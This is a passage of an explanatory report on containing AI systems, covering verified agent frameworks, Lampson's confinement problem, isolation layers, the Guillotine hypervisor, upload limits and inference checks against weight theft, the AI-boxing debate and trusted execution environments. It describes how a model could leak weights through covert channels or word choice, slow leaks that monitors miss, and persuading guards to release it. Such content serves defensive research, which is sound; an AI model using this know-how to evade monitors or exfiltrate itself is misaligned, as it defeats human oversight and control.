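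The world model for the coding agent's boundary guarantee only has to describe what each operating system call does to files and connections. A world model for an AI that runs a power grid would have to describe power lines, weather and demand, much of it as probabilities. The verifier might then prove that the chance of a blackout in a year is below some bound. Dalrymple and colleagues count such bounds as guarantees, and rank the options for each part from weak to strong.

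In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objected that formal proof is hard to apply to the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and it holds for the world only as far as the world model is accurate. The threats that worry people most, such as an engineered pathogen, involve living bodies and societies, and nobody has models of these that could support a proof. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make. Dickson also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles in time, and noted that a distant user can rely on a proof about a physical device only if someone can inspect the device.

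Dalrymple and colleagues allow an inexact model. It may include uncertainty, even uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to, and it may overstate what can go wrong. A cautious model can still support a true guarantee, though a very cautious one would rule out almost everything. The other reply is to choose a bad event closer to the machine. For example, "no message leaves except through the proxy" can be written as a formula without a theory of human beings, whereas nobody can write one for "no message from this system ever harms anyone".

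Dickson's objection seems right about the larger ambition. Spectre is a small example, since the standard model of a computer chip left out something that mattered even though people designed the chip from end to end. The objection is weaker against guarantees at a software boundary. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) makes a related point about TLA+, a language for specifying systems: "To verify a property, we need to have a property to verify!" A designer can use TLA+ to state that a condition holds in the current state and every later one, which is the form of the proxy's invariant. "The agent never proposes a harmful change" has the same form, but nobody has a definition of "harmful".

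Some supporters have therefore adopted more modest goals. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) announced that a newsletter devoted to guaranteed safe AI would drop that name. Its author still liked the original paper, but found the programme "very scifi" and saw more value in relatively easy work on AI security that nobody was doing by default. The author added that the word "guarantee" does not suggest Swiss cheese, a common image for layered defences in which every layer has holes.

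### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney chose a bad event that occurs at the model's boundary, where an agent framework carries out the model's requests. They verify the framework and prove nothing about the model itself. They compare the framework to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure regardless of what caused the pressure to rise.

Their proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It represents the model as a procedure with no body that returns a value of a type called Action. Because the code doesn't specify which value is returned, the proof must cover every possible action at every step, and it therefore holds whatever the model outputs.

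The framework responds to each action with a boundary event, which is either an effect on the outside world or a record that nothing happened. In each step, the framework starts in state s, receives action a, emits event e and moves to state s′. The boundary policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is either true or false for that step.

A simplified version of the coding agent might have four actions: read a file, fetch a package, propose a change, or stop. Its policy could combine the boundary guarantee with a limit on the number of steps. If the model requests a file elsewhere on the server, the framework rejects the request and emits the event "no effect", which satisfies the policy.

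Moon and Varshney describe the framework twice. The abstract model M contains little more than the policy needs, such as a step counter and a list of files read. The operational model I describes how the framework works in detail, including its history of the conversation. A relation R pairs states of M with states of I, and a relation Q pairs their events. I refines M if three conditions hold:

1. The two starting states form a pair under R.
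2. Whenever two states form a pair and I takes a step on some action, M can take a step on the same action that emits a matching event and ends in a matching state.
3. For any two steps matched in this way, if M's step satisfies M's policy, then I's step satisfies I's policy.

In the coding agent, the second condition must be proved separately for each kind of action. When the model requests a permitted file, I opens the file, adds its contents to the conversation and adds one to the step counter. M records the file and adds one to its own counter. M has no counterpart to the conversation, but R does not depend on the conversation, so the new states still match.

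By the soundness theorem, if I refines M and M satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions, then every step of I satisfies I's policy, whatever AI model supplies the actions. The proof applies to any sequence of actions. I and M start in matching states. By the second condition, each step of I has a matching step of M on the same action, and together these steps of M form one possible run. M is safe on every run, so each of these steps is safe, and by the third condition the matching step of I is safe too.

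The theorem concerns events in a model of the software. To apply it to the real server, Moon and Varshney must assume that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the checked interface and appears as an event. The proof does not establish this assumption, which they call effect exclusivity.

The full coding agent violates the assumption because it also runs code to test its changes. The company could add a fifth action for running code, but the framework would emit only a single event, "ran this script", and the script could do whatever the operating system permitted. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if a framework exposes a general command line, the guarantee is only as strong as that command line. The company could prove which files the framework opens for the model, but it would depend on the sandbox to restrict the scripts. Moon and Varshney recommend using both the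 framework and a sandbox. As a reason not to treat a sandbox as proved secure, they mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that stayed hidden for nearly a decade until it was disclosed in April 2026.

The written policy can also be weaker than its writers intended. The file rule in Moon and Varshney's main lemma is that each recorded path begins with the text of the permitted folder's name. On most systems, such a path can still lead outside that folder, for example through a link. Unless other code resolves the path first, the lemma could be true while the agent reads a forbidden file.

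Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines with four kinds of action. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. One version of the process hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property, because a model given the code might write a specification that merely describes it. Three automatic tests then screened the result. One checked that the specification was well formed, and the other two checked that verification failed when the proof was emptied or an error was planted in it.

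A specification with a serious fault passed all three tests. The template for its safety property had a list of tool calls but no list of documents read. When the language model could see the document agent's code, it left the list of tool calls empty. The property "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no tool calls were listed, and the document reads went unchecked. When the code was hidden, the language model recorded document reads as tool calls, so the property did restrict them. Moon and Varshney say a further test should confirm that each safety condition applies to something.

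The guarantee is universal within a very small framework. It does not weaken as models become more capable, but it does as the interface grows, because each new kind of action needs its own argument and is another chance for the policy's writers to leave something out.

### The falling cost of proof

Verifying one small kernel took 25 person-years, so few companies would have considered verifying their own software. AI has changed this quickly. Theorem, a company that develops AI for program verification, reported in February 2026 that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a verification textbook from one proof language to another. People spent about two days on the work, which would have taken an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Translating known material is easier than proving something new about working software, but larger projects followed within months.

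Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. Each test enters the library at a particular point, and according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work covered 239 of these entry points and took a few weeks.

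For each entry point, Claude proved that the test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as writing outside the memory set aside for some data) or a failed assertion (assertions are checks that programmers build into their code). Testing could not have shown this, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs. Rocq, an established proof checker, verified the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

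The proofs for the 123 libraries apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory on a model of Linux. Most servers use other processors, and a library compiled for those is a different program, which the proofs do not cover. The proofs also do not show that a library gives correct answers, or that it is safe when another program calls it in a way the test does not. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the proofs do not cover problems caused by multiple threads, code that a program loads while running, or faulty hardware.

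Even so, trying to prove these properties exposed faults that years of fuzzing had missed. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some of the theorems therefore apply to the repaired code, and users who have not installed the repairs do not have the guarantee.

Other teams have since worked on the most common processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof that covers a Linux process running a complete 64-bit x86 program, including the standard C library. Leip believes it is the first such proof to be published. Most servers use the x86 instruction set, which is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

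Google DeepMind has proved more than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify the 64-bit Arm machine code for the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal. They proved, among other things, forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The proof runs to about 6.5 million lines, although the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the total only as over three million.

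Nobody needs to read those millions of lines, because a program checks them. But the proof also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, three times the length of seL4's C code, and people have to get those right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but Moon and Varshney's empty list of tool calls supports their argument. AI can also help test a specification against the system it describes. In another part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it matched a formal description of Python. Researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one.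 OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and that the rest, roughly 850 programs, were all known edge cases.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs. *Who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, describes such a bug. Its author had Claude attack a compression library that came with proofs in the language Lean. Over more than 105 million test runs, Claude found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, which the proofs did not cover. Moon and Varshney's framework also relies on unproved code, because Dafny translates the verified source into Python, and the Python interpreter has no proof.

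## The view that isolation can hold whatever the model does

To prove that a program behaves well, people have to write down precisely what it should do, and nobody can do that for everything a large language model might produce. Supporters of isolation reply that a defender who controls every path out of the machine can limit the model's effect on the world without knowing what the model computes or why. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, because counting the bytes that cross a cable doesn't require predicting a program's behaviour.

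### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. Access controls can stop the service from reading files the customer hasn't shared, but they don't stop it from passing the shared data to the service's owner. Lampson noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer no evidence. The confinement problem is to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak data, even if confinement stops the program from working.

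On the rented server, the company is the customer and the coding agent is the service. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels are places that the service can write to and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, since a service could encode data in the amount it charges.
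- Covert channels are things that nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the machine.

Later writers classify channels differently. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, counts file locks as covert channels, although Lampson treated them as storage. He defines a timing channel as one that conveys information by when something happens.

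The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson called this "quite impractical", because it rules out even requests to the operating system. A looser rule lets the program call others if the customer trusts them or confines them too. The confined program must also have no memory from one call to the next, or it could leak saved data later.

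For the remaining channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer decides in advance what the program will put into them. A customer does this for a bill by issuing a purchase order. The company could mask the covert channel in its agent's package requests by downloading a fixed list of packages before the agent sees the repository. The requests would then carry no information from the agent, but the agent could not fetch a package that nobody had anticipated.

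Masking the machine's speed is harder. The operating system would have to slow the program down or add unnecessary disk accesses until the program's behaviour matched the customer's specification. Lampson thought this possible but demanding, and doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. If the program can affect the machine's performance at all, it can use methods from information theory to send a message reliably through the noise, though perhaps very slowly. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity.

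Engineers have mostly taken that option. A channel with a capacity of C bits per second can leak at most C × t bits in t seconds, so the protection depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes, while leaking two terabytes of model weights would take about 500,000 years.

### Layers of isolation

Engineers strengthen isolation by reducing what a program shares with everything else. The table lists the common methods, roughly from weakest to strongest.

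| Layer | Still shared with the outside | What must work correctly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | Kernel, files, network, processor | The whole kernel and every permission setting | Almost none |
| Container | Kernel, processor | The whole kernel and the container software | Little |
| System-call interception | A small part of the kernel, processor | The interceptor and the calls it passes on | Slower file and network access; some programs fail |
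| Virtual machine or microVM | Processor, memory chips, virtual devices | The hypervisor, its virtual devices and the processor | Memory and start-up time for a separate kernel |
| Dedicated machine | Network, power, building | Network equipment, firmware and remote-management tools | A whole computer, often idle |
| One-way link | A cable that carries data in one direction | The link's hardware, and the absence of any other path | No replies |
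| Air gap | People, portable media, deliveries | Staff, searches and suppliers | Slow updates and transfers by hand |

With process limits, the kernel gives each running program its own memory and checks its permissions when it requests a file or a connection. Programs make these requests through system calls. Linux has more than 300, and a fault in any one may give a program control of the kernel. A container gives a program its own view of the files, network and other processes, but all containers on a machine share the same kernel. A kernel flaw such as Copy Fail can therefore affect every one of them.

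System-call interception puts a layer between the program and the kernel. This layer may be a filter that blocks calls the program doesn't need, or a substitute kernel, such as Google's gVisor, that handles most calls itself and passes only a few to the real kernel.

A virtual machine goes further by giving each guest its own complete kernel. The hypervisor, the software that runs the guests, presents each one with what looks like a separate computer. A guest that takes over its own kernel still has to defeat the hypervisor to escape. MicroVMs such as Amazon's Firecracker offer only a handful of virtual devices, which leaves less code to attack, and they start in a fraction of a second. The company could run each of its agent's tests in a new microVM and delete it afterwards, which would also satisfy Lampson's rule about memory.

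A dedicated machine has no caches shared between tenants, so it prevents the leaks between tenants that Spectre made famous. A one-way link, or data diode, has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can send data backwards. A laboratory can use one to bring in packages without letting secrets out, and a power station can use one to report temperatures without accepting commands. A single one-way link is not enough for a model that has to receive questions and send answers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) suggests that AI data centres, which may receive far more data than they send, use one-way cables for incoming traffic and a few heavily guarded cables for the rest.

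An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside, so people carry data in and out. Its security then depends on those people and what they bring with them. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems had no internet connection.

A stronger isolation layer does not restrict traffic that the defender deliberately allows. If the company moves its agent from a container to a virtual machine, a kernel flaw matters less, but a package request through the proxy can carry as much information as before.

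### Guillotine

An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as its guests, so a guest may be able to learn about the hypervisor through leaks like those Spectre exploited. In *GUILLOTINE*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) considered this unacceptable for a model that might study its sandbox to learn how to escape, and proposed a hypervisor with its own hardware.

Guillotine has two kinds of core. Model cores run the model's code, and hypervisor cores run only the controlling software. Each kind has its own memory and caches, and no wire connects the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. A hypervisor core, however, can pause a model core, read or change its memory, step through its instructions one at a time, clear its caches or cut its power.

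Model cores also have no direct access to devices. Cloud providers often let guests control a network card directly for speed, but Guillotine forbids this. To use a network card, disk or graphics processor, the model writes a request into a small region of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core, which examines the request and carries it out if it is reasonable. The hardware limits how often the model can signal, so that it cannot overwhelm the hypervisor with requests.

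This separation makes the controlling software simpler, since it no longer has to imitate hardware or divide processor time among guests. Mickens and colleagues want developers to formally verify this software, as others did with seL4.

The design also includes physical controls. Operators can place a model at any of six levels of isolation:

1. Standard: the model communicates under the ordinary checks.
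2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts the model's inputs or outputs, or logs more of them.
3. Severed: the model loses all its connections but stays powered, so that people can examine it.
4. Offline: the machines lose power, and equipment physically disconnects their cables.
5. Decapitation: equipment damages the cables, so that someone has to replace them before the model can run again.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation.

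The controlling software can raise the isolation level by itself but cannot lower it. Five of the seven administrators must agree to relax the isolation, while three are enough to tighten it. A model that tried to manipulate the administrators would need to win over five of them, either to get more freedom or to prevent a tightening, since any three of the others could order one. If the administrators' console and the hypervisor lose contact, the system goes offline.

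Mickens and colleagues presented a design for Guillotine, without a working machine or measurements of its speed. It could slow a model considerably, because generating text requires many operations on graphics processors and the hypervisor has to handle the model's requests to use them. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine makes a model more expensive to run, and suggest that the law could offer reduced liability as an incentive to use it.

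Guillotine's ban on creating new executable memory would also restrict a coding agent less than it appears to. The ban prevents a model from adding machine code to itself, but the processor handles a Python script as data, and an approved interpreter will run any script it receives. An agent with an interpreter can therefore still run general-purpose programs inside its isolated environment.

Guillotine's strongest claims are about protecting the hypervisor from the model. It relies on a "misbehavior detector" to judge whether a permitted message is harmful. Mickens and colleagues include this detector in the trusted computing base but do not specify how it works. The hardware could keep a model from tampering with the detector, but the detector would still have to recognise harmful output, and harmfulness is a semantic property.

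### Limits on outgoing data

Bounding a channel's capacity is more promising when the secret is enormous, as model weights are. A file of S bytes takes 8S/R seconds to cross a link that carries R bits per second. Two terabytes is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which gives these times:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
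| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 1 gigabyte per day | 2,000 days |
| 100 megabytes per day | 20,000 days, or about 55 years |

The last two rows come from *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024), which proposed using a language model to flag outgoing text that looks unnatural. Because the weights are so large, such a filter could make many mistakes and still be useful. Even if operators let through 100 megabytes of flagged text a day, a thief restricted to that text would need decades to get the weights out.

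These figures assume that the thief sends the weights at full size. Published estimates suggest that someone willing to spend heavily on reconstruction could compress them by a factor of 16 to 100, which would cut the transfer time from 185 days to 12 days at the low end of that range and less than two at the high end. A defender therefore has to base the limit on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model.

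The upload limit also has to leave room for answers to customers. Redwood Research argued that these might not need much room. A developer that wants the most capable model for its money trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. If the model then handles far more text than it saw in training, the developer would have done better to spend more on training. Most of the tokens a model handles are ones it reads, and those don't have to leave the data centre. Redwood Research concluded that a company's best model would probably output, over its lifetime, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its own size. It guessed that there was a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to defeat a data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that a serious effort would provide at least a useful line of defence.

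More recent estimates of traffic are less encouraging for a lifetime limit. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimated that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte in size. At that rate, a service sends out as much data as its model contains every day, or 365 times as much in a year. This is still within Redwood Research's few orders of magnitude, but a limit high enough to serve customers would delay a thief by only about a day.

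Compressing the answers makes a lower limit possible. In Redwood Research's scheme, a weaker model whose loss the company could accept runs both inside and outside the protected area. Since both copies make the same predictions, the inner system sends only the information needed to correct them. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested this on real conversations and estimated that it would extend the one day to about five days, or to ten if the weaker model had extra training on the relevant subject. For mathematics and coding answers, asking the strong model to rewrite its reply more concisely before compression extended the time to about 20 days.

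One reader of the article pointed out that a thief who used the whole allowance for outgoing data would leave no room for customers' answers during the theft, which operators would presumably notice. The limit gives operators time to respond and makes a fast theft conspicuous.

Anthropic has put a version of this into practice. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary" limits on data leaving the environments that hold its weights, one of more than 100 security controls for the model Claude Opus 4. Unusual bandwidth use can trigger a block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very hard to remove the weights before being detected. In an accompanying report, Anthropic said that setting the limits had forced it to learn how data flowed out of its systems, and that it might eventually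 have to move the weights to air-gapped networks. The company published neither the limits nor any test of them in these documents, and it did not intend the controls to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who target it specifically.

Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's levels of protection, is intended to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. A draft standard for it goes further than Anthropic's controls. Its control *SC 7.10* requires hardware that physically limits how much data can leave the enclave holding the weights, so the cap holds even if nobody notices an attempt to steal them. The control assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and it calls for other measures where they aren't. According to the draft's *Security Architecture*, anything larger than the cap allows must travel on encrypted physical media,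 which is a serious obstacle to training one model across several sites. The standard still lists the size of the caps among its *Open Questions*.

The coding agent meets the size assumption far better than a public chatbot. Its proposed changes are a few kilobytes each, so the company could limit all outgoing data to 10 megabytes a day. Sending out two terabytes of weights would then take almost 550 years, but sending out a 50-megabyte repository could take five days, and a password a fraction of a second. An intruder could also run the model on the server without moving the weights, a possibility that Redwood Research acknowledged.

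### Checking answers for hidden data

A cap restricts how much data leaves, regardless of its content. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* contrasts such limits with network taps, which record the traffic so that another set of computers can rerun the work and compare the results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of rerun to a server where an attacker hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

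The method relies on how a model's words are chosen. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks one using pseudorandom numbers, which are all determined by a starting value called the seed. A trusted computer with the same model, input and seed should therefore pick the same tokens, and a server that smuggles data in its choice of words has to pick different ones.

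Honest servers sometimes depart from them too, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Rinberg and colleagues found that this left the next token in doubt at only about 2% of positions. For each position t, let Aₜ be the set of tokens that the verifier would accept. An answer that passes can carry at most this many hidden bits:

log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + log₂|A₃| + …

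The term is zero where the verifier accepts only one token. Suppose, as a simplification, that it accepts two tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else. The average is then 0.02 bits per token. A free choice from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would carry about 17 bits, so the check would remove more than 99% of the capacity.

Rinberg and colleagues measured the bound on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using answers to 500 real prompts. For the largest model, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the original capacity, so theft would take over 200 times as long. Stealing a terabyte of weights through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper reports the false alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the main text.

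Verifying an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the trusted computer can process the finished answer in one pass instead of producing it token by token. It can also check only a random sample of answers, as long as the attacker can't predict which ones. The bound assumes that the verifier can be trusted, that nobody can alter the logs, that every outgoing message answers a logged request, and that no side channel exists.

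The check also shows only that the server ran the intended model. Rinberg and colleagues say it offers no defence if revealing the weights is the model's own intended behaviour, because a rerun would produce the same answer. Unlike a cap on outgoing data, this form of verification therefore doesn't give supporters of isolation the defence they want, one that works whatever the model does.

Turning the scores into an alarm was difficult. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 rule classed as dangerous. For every model, this falsely flagged at least 98% of simulated streams of honest traffic within 250 answers. It also missed an attacker who didn't know the seed.

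Their replacement accumulates evidence across whole answers. It starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a stake that the monitor sets using only earlier answers. If the server is honest, A averages no more than q, so E averages no more than 1 and the evidence has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring continues. Allowing another 1 in 200 for a bad estimate of q brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1%. The full monitor averages seven such calculations, each with a different threshold for a suspicious mismatch.

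In tests on four models, the monitor raised no false alarms and always caught the attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed and leaked slowly was harder to catch. The monitor detected the faster of these leaks on two models, but caught almost none within 250 answers on the other two, because honest servers running those models disagreed with the verifier more often.

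The 1% guarantee therefore covers only false alarms, and holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used for calibration. The monitor's detection rate is an empirical result. One leak that it missed carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take more than 260 trillion tokens, or about a year and a half of text at the rate in the OpenAI estimate, but leaking a 256-bit key would take fewer than 10,000 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues describe the method as a way to slow bulk theft, not to prevent the loss of small secrets.

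### Boxing a superintelligence

The boxing debate is an older argument about whether isolation could hold a system much more intelligent than the people containing it. Supporters of boxing think people have given up on it too quickly. A simple circuit can limit bandwidth, and a program cannot exceed that limit by being more intelligent. One argument in a LessWrong discussion of Redwood Research's proposal, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, is that people can reason far more confidently about such a device than about a modern processor.

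Some supporters also want to control what information the system receives. If engineers remove its access to clocks, networks and sources of randomness, a program's run depends only on its input. Apart from rare hardware errors, which are random and so carry almost no information, the system then has only the information people give it. If they gave it abstract mathematics and nothing about human beings, it would have little basis for manipulating anyone. On this view, isolation would barely reduce performance.

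That last claim holds only for a narrow range of work. A system that knows nothing about people might prove theorems, but one developing medicines needs to know biology and chemistry, and one designing a chip factory needs to know about suppliers, tools and existing plants. Even the choice of mathematical problems reveals something about the people who chose them. Isolation also restrains only the isolated system, so a competitor that runs a similar system without it may gain an advantage, which puts pressure on everyone else to loosen their own restrictions.

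Critics also expect people to compromise air gaps. In informal experiments in the 2000s, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who had agreed not to release it, and several of them did. There were only a few trials, some volunteers refused to release it, and the participants did not publish the transcripts, so the experiments show that persuasion is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is.

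Supporters reply that releasing anything should require several people to agree. If a system had a one-in-five chance of persuading each guard, and the guards decided independently, it would persuade all four members of a group with probability 0.2⁴, or about 1 in 600. But guards who work together share information and incentives, so an argument that persuades one of them is more likely to persuade the next. A system that runs for years can also try many times. Guillotine's voting rules reduce the risk in the same way and rely on the same assumption of independence.

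Critics add that a dangerous system may need very little bandwidth. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much a few bits can convey. In one experiment, a small model attempted a problem, asked a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions, and then revised its answer. Among problems that the small model failed and the stronger model could solve, this corrected 23% to 72% on easier sets and 7% to 38% on harder ones. On some of the easier sets, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so the ten bits from the stronger model explain only part of the improvement. They mattered more on difficult coding problems, where the stronger model had knowledge that the small one lacked.

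The engineering case for isolation is therefore strongest for large secrets and for effects that a device can count or block. The containment failures of 2026 involved systems well short of superintelligence, and nobody has tested isolation against anything stronger. A perfectly enforced cap of a few kilobytes a day would keep the model's weights in but still let out a page of advice, and people outside would have to decide whether to follow it.

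## The view that hardware should enforce the limits

Isolation separates the coding agent from the cloud provider's other customers, but the provider still controls the hypervisor, and whoever controls an ordinary hypervisor can read everything in the virtual machines running on it. Some engineers therefore want the chip to provide security guarantees, because it sits below any software that an attacker could take over. A chip can hold a secret that software cannot read, and it can block certain operations regardless of which program is running.

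Chip makers have already applied this idea in commercial processors designed to hide data from the machine's operator. Researchers and lawmakers also want chips that restrict where and how buyers can use them, but most of those designs are still proposals.

### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps code and data secret even from the machine's operator. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, these environments aim to protect the confidentiality and integrity of entire virtual machines, even when attackers fully control the system's software. Cloud providers sell this protection as confidential computing. Intel's current version for virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects individual programs.

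Suppose that the company wants to run model weights on the rented server without letting the provider see them. It puts an encrypted copy of the weights on the server and keeps the key in its own office. The server then has to earn the key:

1. Root key. During manufacture, the chip maker places a secret in each processor. The processor derives a private signing key from it, and the maker issues a certificate for the matching public key.
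2. Measured start-up. When the protected virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. Encrypted memory. The processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory, using a key that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have.
4. Attestation. The company sends the server a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number, the hash, and a new public key whose private half exists only inside the virtual machine.
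5. Key release. The company checks the signature against the maker's certificate, the hash against the software it expects, and the random number to make sure that nobody has replayed an old report. If all three are right, it encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key and sends it.

In step 2, the processor can combine many pieces of software into one measurement. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the pieces in the order they load, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings, then

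h₁ = H(c₁), and hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ cₙ)

Changing any piece, or loading the pieces in another order, changes the final value.

Comparing two hashes is decidable, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. The company only checks which program is running and doesn't predict what it will do, so attestation cannot show that the program is safe. If the company's own serving software has a bug that exposes the weights, the processor will correctly attest to the version with the bug. Memory encryption doesn't hide how long a computation takes, so timing leaks may also remain.

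### Extending the protection to AI chips

Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting the main processor is not enough. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100 encrypts data travelling between it and the main processor, but not data in its own memory or on the direct links between GPUs. A model spread across several H100s therefore has to send its data through the main processor to keep it secret.

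Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says that the weights, prompts, intermediate results and generated tokens stay protected on the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them. A customer checks two attestation reports, one for the virtual machine and one for the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of signatures proves valid.

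The trusted computing base therefore grows to include two makers' chips, firmware and signing keys. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that the base also includes the protected virtual machine, which can fully configure the GPU, and that joining the two systems gives attackers more places to attack.

In 2024, OpenAI called for hardware of this kind to protect its own models. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* reported that OpenAI wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reached a GPU, and only authorised GPUs to be able to decrypt them. Blackwell supplies encryption and attestation, but a developer still has to run the service that holds the keys and decides which machines may have them. A thief who took over that service would not need to attack the chips.

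### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built a consumer service on these principles. Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple aims to prevent anyone but the user, including Apple's administrators, from seeing the data in a request.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how a phone enforces this. Apple publishes a measurement of every software release in a log that it can add to but cannot alter without detection. Before sending anything, the phone checks the servers' certificates and attestation reports. It then encrypts the request so that only servers running a release in the log can read it. The equipment that routes the request can read only what it needs to pick a server.

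The servers lack most of the usual administration tools, including a remote command line and general-purpose logging. They delete a user's data after answering, and they choose new random keys for their storage at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. They also run only code that Apple has signed, so the coding agent could not compile a program and test it there. Apple gets part of its guarantee by making the servers less general-purpose.

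Apple also plans for attackers with physical access to a server. Before sealing each server, it photographs the components at high resolution and sets a tamper switch. Its teams check the hardware again at the data centre while an observer from outside Apple watches. Because a server could still be compromised, Apple limits what an attacker would gain. The phone's request carries no information about who sent it, a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and only a small group of servers can decrypt any one request. An attacker who captured one server would get a small share of requests but could not target a particular person.

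Outsiders can check much of this. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of logging it, along with source code for some security-critical parts. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers inspect releases, check that the log is consistent, and run a release on a Mac to study or modify it. Researchers can therefore establish what the published software does and whether it matches its log entry, but not, from the software alone, that the chips in the data centre keep their keys secret. Inspecting a program can also reveal faults without proving that none remain.

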